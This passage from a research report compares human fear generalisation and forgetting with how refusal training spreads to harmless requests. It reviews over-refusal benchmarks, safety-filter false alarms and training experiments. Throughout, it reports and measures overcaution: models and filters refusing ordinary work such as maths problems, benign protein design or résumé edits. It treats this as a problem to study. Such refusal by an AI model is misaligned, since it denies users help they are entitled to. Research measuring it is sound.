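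According to Dunsmoor and Murphy, people who receive shocks paired with a bear, a cow and a gorilla conclude that mammals predict shock, while people who receive shocks paired with odd mammals link the shock to each animal separately. The second group is therefore less afraid of a new mammal.

For refusal training, this predicts an asymmetry. Suppose two models are trained to refuse requests for help with hurting people, one on typical requests, such as how to build a bomb, and the other on unusual ones, such as how to weaken a ladder so that a neighbour falls. The first model should learn to refuse the whole category and become more likely to refuse harmless questions about ladders. The second should learn to refuse requests about sabotaged ladders, but the effect on harmless questions about explosives should be smaller. The influence of a single training step is symmetric, so this difference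 would have to come from something else, such as an inferred category.

### Attempts to replicate the typicality effect

Even in the original experiment, the asymmetry appeared in skin conductance but not in people's ratings of how likely a shock was. Wong and Beckers (2021), in *Trait anxiety is associated with reduced typicality asymmetry in fear generalization*, found almost the reverse in 96 students with either low or high anxiety. The asymmetry appeared only in the low-anxiety students' ratings, and typicality did not affect skin conductance in either group.

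The high-anxiety students expected shocks from new members of the category after both kinds of training. Wong and Beckers argue that atypical examples leave it unclear whether other members are dangerous, and that anxious people treat unclear cases as threats. A language model with a strong general tendency to refuse might likewise show no asymmetry, because it would refuse the unclear cases too.

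The study closest to refusal is *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* (Kesim, Pittig and Wong, 2024), which analysed 108 students who could avoid a loud noise by giving up a hypothetical reward. A student who chose 60% protection, for example, had a 40% chance of hearing the noise after a threatening picture and kept 40% of the reward. The researchers expected students trained on typical animals to show more avoidance of new animals. Over the whole test, however, avoidance differed more between new animals from the threatening category and new animals from the safe one in the group trained on atypical animals.

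The groups did not differ reliably in the first third of the test. Since none of the new animals led to noise, Kesim and colleagues think the later difference arose because avoidance faded more slowly after atypical training. The result does not support the original effect and is only weak evidence for the opposite one.

*Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog* (Zaman, Wester and colleagues, 2026) is a later registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect the data. The researchers analysed data from 74 people, twice as many as in the original study, and found no asymmetry in either ratings or skin conductance. They still found none when they scored skin conductance by the methods of both earlier studies.

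This is a clear failure to replicate, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. For the ratings, the data were only about twice as likely if there was no asymmetry as if there was one. The statistics for skin conductance were much more strongly against an asymmetry. However, averaged over the test, skin conductance was not reliably higher for new members of the shocked category than for those of the safe one, so it showed no spread of fear that could have been asymmetric.

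In all three later studies, ratings or avoidance showed that fear spread to new members of the category. The evidence that fear spreads within a category is much better than the evidence that typical examples increase the spread. The forecast about bombs and ladders is worth testing, but the experiments on people give little reason to be confident in it.

### Learners who follow a rule

In the colour experiments by Lee and colleagues, many people's responses followed a rule that similarity to the trained colour doesn't capture. In the first experiment, students predicted whether a vending machine would deliver a snack. A blue-green circle on the machine led to a snack 75% of the time. Some students also saw a slightly greener or bluer circle that never led to one. All the students then rated 11 colours ranging from green to blue and described the rule they had used. The second experiment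 replaced the snack with a shock.

| Reported rule | Snack, one colour (73 people) | Snack, two colours (46) | Shock, one colour (38) | Shock, two colours (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The greener (or bluer), the more likely | 59% | 74% | 21% | 42% |
| Only the trained colour leads to it | 11% | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| No relationship | 25% | 2% | 37% | 3% |
| Other | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Some people trained on two colours, one rewarded and one unrewarded. Among those who reported a directional rule, ratings rose steeply between the unrewarded and the rewarded colour and stayed high to the end of the range. Those who singled out the rewarded colour gave their highest ratings at or next to it, and lower ratings on both sides.

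When Lee and colleagues averaged the results of everyone trained on two colours in the shock experiment, the curve peaked one step beyond the shocked colour, but neither subgroup showed a reliable peak shift. In the snack experiment, the average barely fell at the far end because three-quarters of the group followed a directional rule. This is the averaging effect described in the discussion of Spence's theory.

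The second colour also changed which rule people chose. Of the 48 people across the two experiments who saw two colours and reported a directional rule, 46 chose the direction that fitted their training. With only one colour, the training gave no reason to prefer either direction, but 35 of the 43 people with a directional rule in the snack experiment chose green. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because many of them associated green with "go". A learner's existing knowledge can thus determine where side effects fall, even when the training examples favour neither direction.

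The percentages should be treated with caution because Lee and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants for failing to learn the task. They also asked about rules after the test, so some people may have worked out a rule from their own answers. But Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, also found that fear gradients had different shapes in people who followed directional rules and people who went by similarity.

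Directional rules could also explain the steadily rising curves that Livesey and McLaren described. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, such a rule is probably easiest to apply at the extremes of the range. For example, someone who has learned that one class is darker than the other should find the darkest stimulus easiest to classify.

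A language model that had learned such a rule would contradict the simple similarity hypothesis. If its forbidden examples are all more technical than its permitted ones, it may learn "the more technical the question, the more dangerous". It should then refuse a harmless question in advanced mathematics at least as often as a harmless question close to the target. Damage would stay high or rise with distance in one direction, and averaging over all directions could hide this.

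### Retrieval-induced forgetting

Unlearning removes knowledge, so human forgetting is a closer comparison for it than fear. In one well-known effect, practising some members of a category makes other members harder to recall. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, had people study pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana", then practise recalling half the items from half the categories with cues such as "fruit–or". People later recalled 74% of the practised items, 49% of the items from unpractised categories, and 38% of the unpractised items from practised categories.

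Practising "orange" therefore lowered recall of the unpractised fruits by 11 percentage points relative to the other categories. The researchers call this retrieval-induced forgetting. It affected common members of a category more than rare ones, which fits the idea that the forgetting comes from competition. When someone tries to recall "orange", "banana" is likely to come to mind and interfere, while a rarer fruit is not.

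Psychologists disagree about what happens to the memory of "banana". Some think the mind inhibits this competing memory, which stays weaker afterwards. Others think the memory is intact, but the practised word comes to mind first and blocks it. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a review, cites brain-imaging evidence for inhibition but notes that researchers have not yet directly compared active suppression with the alternatives.

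One way to separate the two accounts is to test the memory with an independent cue, one that played no part in practice. If "banana" itself has become weaker, it should also be harder to recall from a cue such as "yellow". Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the Reliability of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, reproduced the basic effect with students and with people recruited online, but did not find it with independent cues. Earlier experiments had found it with such cues, and supporters of inhibition rely on those results.

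The same question arises after unlearning, because a wrong answer may mean that the network has lost the knowledge or only that another answer has displaced the correct one. A network's output probabilities add up to 1, so training it to answer "orange" to the cue "fruit" leaves less probability for "banana". The network might still answer "banana" to a different question. A test of collateral damage should therefore include several different questions about each fact.

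Retrieval-induced forgetting comes from strengthening other memories, not from a prohibition, since nobody tells people to forget "banana". The closest parallel in unlearning is training on a retain set, which might also weaken related facts that the set leaves out.

### Nonmonotonic plasticity

Competition between memories also leads to a different prediction about similarity. In their nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis, Kenneth Norman and colleagues proposed that a memory doesn't change if it stays inactive, weakens if it becomes moderately active, and strengthens if it becomes strongly active.

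An invented formula shows the shape. Let a be a memory's activation, from 0 to 1, and let the change in its strength be

change = a(a − 0.6)

The change is −0.05 at an activation of 0.1, −0.09 at 0.3 and −0.05 at 0.5. It is zero at 0.6 and +0.27 at 0.9. If thinking of one item activates others in proportion to their similarity to it, items at a similarity of 0.3 weaken the most, very different items hardly change, and very similar ones become stronger.

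Performance plotted against similarity would therefore dip in the middle, whereas the similarity hypothesis predicts that damage declines steadily with distance. An experimenter who tests only two levels of similarity could easily miss the dip, so the experiment needs at least three well-separated levels. With test items at similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, damage would appear to fall with distance, while with items at 0.9 and 0.3 it would appear to rise.

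In *Competition between items in working memory leads to forgetting*, Lewis-Peacock and Norman (2014) tested the hypothesis by recording brain activity while people held two pictures in mind and switched attention between them. A program trained to recognise patterns in the recordings estimated how strongly each picture was active at a given moment. In a surprise memory test later, participants did worse on pictures from trials in which both had been about equally active than on pictures from trials in which they had switched decisively from one to the other.

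The result fits the hypothesis, because a picture that narrowly loses the competition is moderately active. But the researchers observed natural variation in activity rather than controlling it, so a lapse in concentration could have both made a switch less decisive and left a poorer memory. The experiment also measured activation rather than similarity, so applying it to collateral damage requires assuming that more similar items become more active.

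The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it doesn't specify in advance how much activation counts as moderate. A supporter can explain a steady fall in damage with distance by saying that even the closest test items were only moderately active, and a rise by saying that all the items were active enough to lie on the other side of the dip. A fair test would have to estimate the position of the dip from one set of items and then predict the losses in another.

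In the linear models of training, the change in a neighbour's score is proportional to its overlap with the trained case, so it never reverses as similarity increases. A similar dip in a network would need another cause, such as retain-set training that protects the closest neighbours but not those slightly further away.

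## Benchmarks of over-refusal in released models

Researchers can send the same set of harmless requests to dozens of released models, so benchmarks of over-refusal cover many more learners than a typical laboratory experiment. But a benchmark can reveal a generalisation gradient only if it includes a fair sample of requests at several known distances from the target. Four widely used benchmarks differ in when they count a harmless request as "near" a harmful one, and none sorts its requests by measured distance.

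### Four ways to choose near neighbours

XSTest measures how often models refuse safe questions that share words with harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe questions of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. In 2023, the chat model Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%. It fully refused 96% of questions that placed an unsafe act in a safe context, such as a game, but 12% of privacy questions about public figures and institutions.

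Many individual failures fit Röttger and colleagues' suspicion that single words trigger refusals, but the benchmark's ten question types differ in both wording and topic, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Training was also only part of the cause. Without the system prompt, the same model fully refused 14% of the questions, so more than half of its original full refusals depended on that prompt.

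*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five requests that should be harmless but still provoke refusals. "How can I break into a house?" became a question from someone who had lost their keys. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless, which left 80,000 prompts. Some rewrites stayed closer to the original than others. A question about killing a person could become one about killing a character in a video game or one about making a prop knife for a play. Measuring those distances would have made it possible to test whether similarity to a harmful request predicts refusal.

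PHTest, the data set of An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, defines nearness by the model's own behaviour. A program builds each prompt piece by piece to maximise

log P(prompt) + β log P(refusal | prompt)

The first term keeps the prompt fluent, the second makes a refusal more likely, and β sets the balance between them. If β is too large, the prompts tend to become truly harmful. This method can't test whether nearness predicts refusal, because it defines nearness by the probability of refusal. But it can find refusals that a search for shared words would miss, and many of the refused prompts contain no harmful words.

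An and colleagues also measured how likely a small Llama 2 model was to begin its reply to each XSTest prompt with a refusal, and found differences of degree that are not visible in counts of refusals. In a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmful prompt had the higher probability of refusal about 79% of the time. The harmless prompts that the model refused therefore tended to lie closer to its boundary between refusing and answering than the harmful ones did.

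In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write prompts that look harmful and another judge whether they really were. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it. This produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, and human annotators also checked the test set.

### How selection, labels and scoring affect the rates

Refusal rates are much higher on prompts chosen because models refused them. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full OR-Bench set but 91% of its "hard" subset, which consists of prompts that at least three large models had refused. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same group of models on several benchmarks, the average refusal rate was 6% on OR-Bench, 12% on XSTest, 14% on PHTest and 40% on FalseReject. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) provokes refusals more directly, partly by instructing a language model to add many sensitive words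 and phrases to a harmless request.

The way a benchmark selects requests can also hide a gradient. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests near the target and 1% of those far away. All the refusals are of provocative requests, which make up 10% of the near requests and 2% of the far ones, and the model refuses half of them at each distance. A benchmark that keeps only provocative requests would show a refusal rate of 50% at both distances. Only the number of requests kept at each distance would still reflect the gradient, and balancing the set by distance would remove that difference too. A high refusal rate near a forbidden category is therefore not evidence of a gradient unless the benchmark also includes a fair sample of more distant requests.

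The label "harmless" is another source of error. One prompt that OR-Bench labels harmless is a request for "misleading information about marginalized communities that I should be aware of". Three hired annotators agreed on only 43% of a sample of prompts, although two experts later flagged just 2.9% of the hard subset. Disputed prompts are probably most common close to the target. If a benchmark labels them all harmless, it will count some justified refusals as collateral damage and overstate the damage near the target.

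An and colleagues label 2,069 of their prompts harmless and 1,191 controversial. Claude 2.1 refused 70% of the harmless prompts, while its successor Claude 3 Sonnet refused 34%. On controversial prompts the rate fell less, from 87% to 62%. XSTest had shown no such improvement between the two models. The smaller drop on controversial prompts suggests that the developer mainly reduced mistaken refusals and kept more of those that reflect a policy choice.

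Measured refusal rates also depend on how answers are scored. Röttger and colleagues scored answers by hand and with a program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry". On safe questions, the program counted 13.2% of GPT-4's answers as refusals, while the human count was 6.4% full refusals and 2% partial refusals. One of the program's false positives was a reply that began by expressing sympathy for the death of a hamster.

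How a benchmark counts partial answers can also change the rate. Llama 3.1 405B complied fully with 56% of the FalseReject prompts, but the figure rises to 75% if safe partial answers count as help. If partial answers are most common at intermediate distances, counting them as help would change the shape of the damage curve as well as its height.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on 600 harmful prompts and on the hard subset of harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order on both sets). This is weak evidence for the similarity hypothesis, because a general reluctance to answer prompts of any kind would produce the same correlation.

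The relationship also has exceptions. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 57% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 3.5% and refused 13%. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the three models that voted on which prompts were harmless, which may have favoured it, but a gap this large suggests that a model can refuse nearly all harmful prompts without refusing so many harmless ones.

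Those scores are now out of date, and evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reports that in coding tests related to computer security, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

In biology, *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and concluded that models can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more biology in general. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from the same benchmark. Among 13 models, Beam had the second-highest score for refusing 398 high-risk requests, at 64.6%. It responded as expected to 97.2% of 144 benign requests, just below the range of 97.7% to 100% for the other models.

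Comparing categories is more informative than comparing models, because every category below was tested on the same models. If refusal spreads to neighbouring prompts, one might expect models to refuse harmless prompts most often near the categories they refuse most firmly. The table averages Cui and colleagues' results for the 20 models scored on both the harmful prompts and the full set of 80,000 harmless ones.

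| Category | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99% | 11% |
| Harassment | 93% | 12% |
| Illegal activity | 91% | 21% |
| Unethical conduct | 90% | 11% |
| Hate | 90% | 9% |
| Harmful activities | 88% | 7% |
| Deception | 88% | 9% |
| Violence | 87% | 8% |
| Privacy | 87% | 15% |
| Sexual content | 80% | 13% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1, so how firmly models refuse harmful requests on a topic is a poor predictor of how often they refuse harmless requests on the same topic. Models refused harmful requests about self-harm most firmly, but they refused harmless requests about illegal activity almost twice as often as harmless ones about self-harm. Claude 2.1 refused every harmful prompt in all ten categories, yet its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% for self-harm to 74% for illegal activity.

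This result can still be consistent with the similarity hypothesis if harmless prompts lie closer to harmful ones in some categories than in others. The harmless prompts in the illegal category include "How can I create street art while avoiding legal consequences?", which is arguably a request for help with evading the law. Those in the sexual category include a request to describe a passionate moment between a committed couple, which is much easier to tell from a forbidden request. But without measured distances, this explanation could fit almost any ranking. The comparison is also rough because it covers only ten categories, with about 60 harmful prompts in each.

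### Matched requests about proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a gradient. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three requests about computational protein design, keeping the task the same within each set and changing the protein. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. The researchers call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use, according to how regulators classify the protein's source. They put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. The table gives the refusal rates of eight of them.

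| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Ten of the 19 models refused at least a tenth of the dual-use requests, and all ten refused the benign ones less often. In six of the ten, the refusal rate rose at both steps. This pattern fits the similarity hypothesis, but actual risk also rises with similarity here, so a model that refused requests strictly according to their actual danger, with no spillover, could produce the same rising curve. In Honig and Slivka's pigeon experiment, by contrast, the shock followed only one colour, so any gradient across the others had to come from how the pigeons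 generalised.

The benign requests avoid this problem because none involves a dangerous protein. Models refuse between 0% and 92% of them, so one model can refuse most of the harmless requests that another answers. Some models also refuse them much more often than the BioTIER results would suggest. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts and in the models they cover, so neither gives a general refusal rate for harmless biology requests.

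Refusals depended on the task as well as the protein. Across four Claude models, refusals of benign requests ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme and 100% for making a protein more stable, although the last category had only three requests. Across all three risk levels, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts but 57% of structure-prediction requests, whereas three of the Claude models refused script requests least often. A single map of biology topics couldn't predict both patterns, which is why the similarity hypothesis refers to the learner's own representations.

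Claude's refusals also seem to follow a rule. Changing the protein from benign to borderline raised refusals from 10% to 100% for structure prediction, but only from 27% to 35% for scripts. If the protein and the task each added a fixed amount to a refusal score, changing the protein should have had a large effect on both. A rule such as "block work on a pathogen's proteins unless it is only data analysis" fits better, though the evidence is thin because there were only five borderline scripting requests.

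Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and both refused every dual-use request. The dual-use rate had no room to rise, so the benchmark can't show whether 4.7 had also become more inclined to refuse the behaviour being forbidden. Testing whether the two kinds of refusal rise together would require harmful requests that the models sometimes answer.

### False alarms by separate filters

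A refusal from a released product may come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Some developers add one to check requests or answers and block those it scores as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues think something like this explains the Claude results. On a further set of 15 clearly harmful requests, every Claude refusal was a notice that a content filter had acted. Changing the system prompt shifted the refusal rates of the two Claude models tested this way by at most 7 percentage points, but shifted those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87. The researchers therefore attribute the difference between companies to the whole route to the model, which may include filters, and not to the model's weights alone.

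A trained filter also learns its own target, so similarity might predict its false alarms too. But that similarity would need to be measured in the filter's representations. Distances measured inside the chat model could predict the false alarms poorly even if the hypothesis were correct, because the chat model may never have processed the blocked request.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how different the two sources of refusal can be. Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely over-refuses prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But separate filters for biology and computer security reroute some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions.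 Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and computer-security questions.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This is compatible with a refusal rate near 100% on particular subjects. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security, and the filters acted in all of those and no others, 96% of sessions would have no fallback, but a test made up of those subjects would have a refusal rate of 100%. A rate near 100% for a whole subject also suggests that the filters cover the topic as a whole, with little variation within it. Testing whether they trigger less often as questions get further from the topic would require questions from neighbouring subjects, such as nutrition or ordinary programming.

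A fallback also harms the user less than a refusal, because the older model may still answer. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one including the fallback answers and one counting each fallback as a failure. For a damage curve, the first set is closer to measuring the help the user loses, while the second measures how often the filter acts.

Some reported false alarms involved requests that obviously resembled those the filter was meant to block. The news story *It blocked us at 'hello'* lists complaints that Fable 5 wouldn't help edit an application security architect's résumé or work on software for managing a laboratory. Another user reported that the filter acted at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only message was "hello!". Similarity between that message and a dangerous request can't explain the alarm. The filter may have reacted to something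 else in the session, such as the coding program's own instructions, or the account may have had a fault. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common either kind of false alarm was.

Developers also accept some false alarms on purpose. For Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for computer security because the model had become more capable in that area. The company expected its filters to keep blocking some benign uses. It reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though the filters were still more likely to act than those on Claude Opus 5. A developer can widen the margin by lowering the score at which a filter acts, which can block requests less similar to the forbidden ones without changing what the filter has learned.

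## Experiments that train models to refuse

Researchers who train a model themselves, rather than testing a released one, can change the refusal examples, the harmless examples or the model's representations one at a time and measure how each change affects over-refusal.

### The number of refusal examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) describes an experiment in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies, most of them refusals. With 500 to 1,000 harmful instructions, the model gave far fewer harmful answers. With 2,000, it also gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. All versions still answered ordinary instructions.

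More refusal examples made refusal spread further. The exemplar model predicts this, whereas the size principle predicts that more examples from the same source will tighten the boundary. The test is rough, because adding the examples also raised the share of harmful instructions in the training set from 0.5% to 9%. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the real problem was a shortage of contrast examples like those in XSTest.

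They also found that refusal spreads less well to requests in a different form. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", followed harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", more often than models trained to refuse instructions. The two requests mean almost the same thing, so their grammatical form must have counted towards the distance between them.

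*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) confirms that over-refusal on XSTest rises with the number of safety examples, and finds that small, carefully selected sets do better. But the size of the effect depends on what the replies say. Kim and Kim raised the number of harmful requests from 256 to 2,048, alongside 1,024 ordinary instructions. The share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 48% to 16% when every reply was a bare refusal sentence, but only from 71% to 70% when every reply only explained what was wrong with the request. The contrast was weaker in three other models, and in one of them the share fell by 11 percentage points with either kind of reply.

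### Harmless rewrites at three distances

Measuring a gradient requires harmless requests at several distances from the training examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made these from the harmful training requests. They had the language model GPT-4o list the harmless parts of each request, then rewrite it to keep those parts and remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, the researchers had it try again.

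GPT-4o then wrote three more versions of each harmless request. The closest version kept every object and action but changed the wording. The next could drop one object or action, and the furthest could drop any number. For the filing cabinet request, the furthest version was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The learner was a version of Llama 3 that refused very little to begin with. Its training minimised

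α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with helpful answers)

so α sets the weight of the refusal examples, and α = 1 means training on refusals alone.

| Harmless test request | Refused before training | Refused after, α = 0.2 | Refused after, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
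| Any number dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

With α = 0.2, refusal falls as the requests get further from the training examples, as the similarity hypothesis predicts. Training on refusals alone gives an almost flat curve, like the flat gradients of pigeons that had no unrewarded or unpunished periods for comparison. However, a refusal rate cannot go above 100%, and this limit could hide a slope in the underlying refusal scores.

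The main weakness of this experiment is that the rewrites furthest from the training request are also the vaguest. A question about obtaining documents from an office is less objectionable than one about getting into a filing cabinet, so a model might answer it for that reason and not because of its distance.

Results from Llama 2, which had already had safety training, make this worry more serious. Before the experiment it refused 22.2% of the nearest requests and 3.2% of the furthest. After further training with α = 0.2, in a variant where each refusal followed a short agreeable opening, it refused 66.9%, 66.1%, 62.3% and 31.7% across the four distances. The increases, which are the measure of collateral damage, were 44.8, 49.5, 47.4 and 28.5 percentage points. Damage was therefore about the same at the first three distances and dropped only at the vaguest. (The earlier slope might itself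 be a side effect of Llama 2's original safety training, in which case subtracting it removes part of the gradient.)

A better set of rewrites would change the subject without losing detail. For example, replacing the filing cabinet with a garden shed and the documents with a rake would make the request less like an office burglary but keep it just as specific.

Xue and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They trained Llama 2 on refusals alone and gave it everyday requests from a dialogue collection called Koala. For each request, they averaged its cosine similarity to the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest harmless rewrites of the training requests. The requests the model refused had higher averages than those it answered. This measure is close to an exemplar model because it uses only the nearest stored cases. But the representations seem to come from the model after its refusal training,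 which could itself have made those of refused requests more similar, so a forecast would need representations from before that training.

### Refusals of maths problems

In the same study, some of the wrongly refused requests barely resembled the harmful ones. After training with about 22,000 Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, up from none. When Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca instructions with 248 contrast examples made from the harmless rewrites of the training requests, the model refused 1.0% of the maths problems.

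The table gives refusal rates after four kinds of training. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a rule rewards or penalises them. The last column gives refusal rates on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Model and training | Harmless examples | Maths problems | Database tasks | OR-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, written refusals | Alpaca | 96% | 99% | 100% |
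| Llama 3, written refusals | Matched | 1% | 5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, written refusals | Alpaca | 30% | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, written refusals | Matched | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Llama 2, refusals after an agreeable opening | Alpaca | 51% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 2, refusals after an agreeable opening | Matched | 1% | 3% | 55% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Matched | 0% | 1% | 57% |

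In the two Llama 3 rows with Alpaca, both trained models refused nearly all the OR-Bench prompts, but only the one trained on written refusals also refused maths. Its damage curve was nearly flat, while the curve for the model trained with reinforcement learning was very steep, although both runs used the same original model and the same two sets of requests. Similarity between requests, measured before training, would have given the same forecast for both. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, which may have kept the damage local.

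It is surprising that 248 examples about things like filing cabinets reduced refusals of maths problems, because in an exemplar model with fixed attention weights, a contrast example helps only the cases similar to it. The result makes more sense if the examples changed which features the model used. Alpaca instructions differ from harmful requests in style, length and subject as well as in harm, so a model could fit the training set by answering whatever looks like an Alpaca instruction and refusing everything else. It might then refuse a maths problem. The matched examples share the style and subject of the harmful requests, which leaves harm as the best way to tell them apart.

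The matched examples weakened the prohibition somewhat. Across three sets of harmful requests, the Llama 3 model trained on written refusals complied with 2% to 8% of requests when trained with the matched examples, compared with 0% to 1.4% when trained with Alpaca. That difference is far too small for a general loss of refusal to explain the change on maths. A cleaner comparison would include 248 randomly chosen Alpaca instructions, because the two sets of harmless examples differ greatly in size.

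These results only partly match those from animals. Periods of silence were enough to make pigeons respond to a tone's frequency, and a blank disc was enough to make them respond to the angle of a line. On that evidence, ordinary instructions should have made refusal more selective, but these models refused maths. One possible reason is that a language model has many more ways to tell two collections of text apart than a pigeon has to tell a tone from silence, and most of them have nothing to do with harm. The weighting matters too, since Bianchi and colleagues also used Alpaca and their models kept answering ordinary instructions.

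### How close contrast examples need to be

Xue and colleagues also tried contrast examples made from the more distant rewrites. The Llama 3 model refused 21% of the everyday requests from Koala after training with the closest examples, 55% with examples that could drop one element, and 60% with the vaguest examples. It refused 57% after training with Alpaca, so most of the benefit disappeared once the examples could drop one element. Vagueness is again a possible cause, because the model can't learn that a detail is harmless from examples that leave it out.

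After training with the examples closest to harmful requests, the model complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 3.5% and 4.2% after training with the other two sets. Spence's theory predicts this, because permission learned for requests very similar to the harmful ones spreads to the harmful ones.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures both over-refusal and refusal of harmful prompts, using new pairs of prompts close to the boundary, one to refuse and one to answer. Adding harmless boundary examples to the training cut over-refusal from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusal of harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. The drop in over-refusal is about seven times as large, though a developer may well care more about one harmful answer than about seven needless refusals. In the fear experiment by Vervoort and colleagues, by contrast, learning that related figures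 were safe did not reduce people's fear of the figure paired with a shock.

Collecting contrast examples can introduce bias. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The model being trained writes four replies to each prompt, and the method keeps the prompt only if at least one reply isn't a refusal. That reply becomes the training answer. An 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its replies, and the method kept 91% of the prompts, dropping those the model refused all four times.

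If refusals had been spread randomly across prompts, the model would have refused all four times on only 0.175⁴, or 0.1%, of them. It did so on 9%, so the refusals were concentrated on particular prompts. The method discards any prompt with four refusals, which leaves the training set without the harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently. Taking the answers from another model would avoid this problem.

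### Lowering similarity before refusal training

In all these experiments, the distance between requests depended on the requests themselves, whereas Lu and colleagues changed the distance inside the model. They first estimated kernel similarity, the extent to which a training step on one prompt changes the output on another, for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. To limit the computation, they looked only at the first word or word fragment of the reply. Similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high throughout refusal training, and the model's probability of refusing rose and fell together for both.

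They then added a short stage before refusal training, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. This stage changes the representations at a middle layer and leaves the later layers frozen. It pushes apart harmful and harmless prompts whose cosine similarity is above 0.25, and pulls together prompts of the same kind whose similarity is below 0.75. Pairs further past the threshold get more weight. For example, a harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.85 get a weight of 0.60 (0.85 − 0.25), compared with 0.10 for a pair at 0.35.

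Afterwards, kernel similarity between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was much lower, and similarities between other kinds of prompt had changed only slightly. The next step was ordinary refusal training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 66% | 34% | 80% | 95% |
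| Refusal training with the 250 harmless prompts added | 74% | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| Separation stage, then refusal training | 93% | 71% | 91% | 94% |

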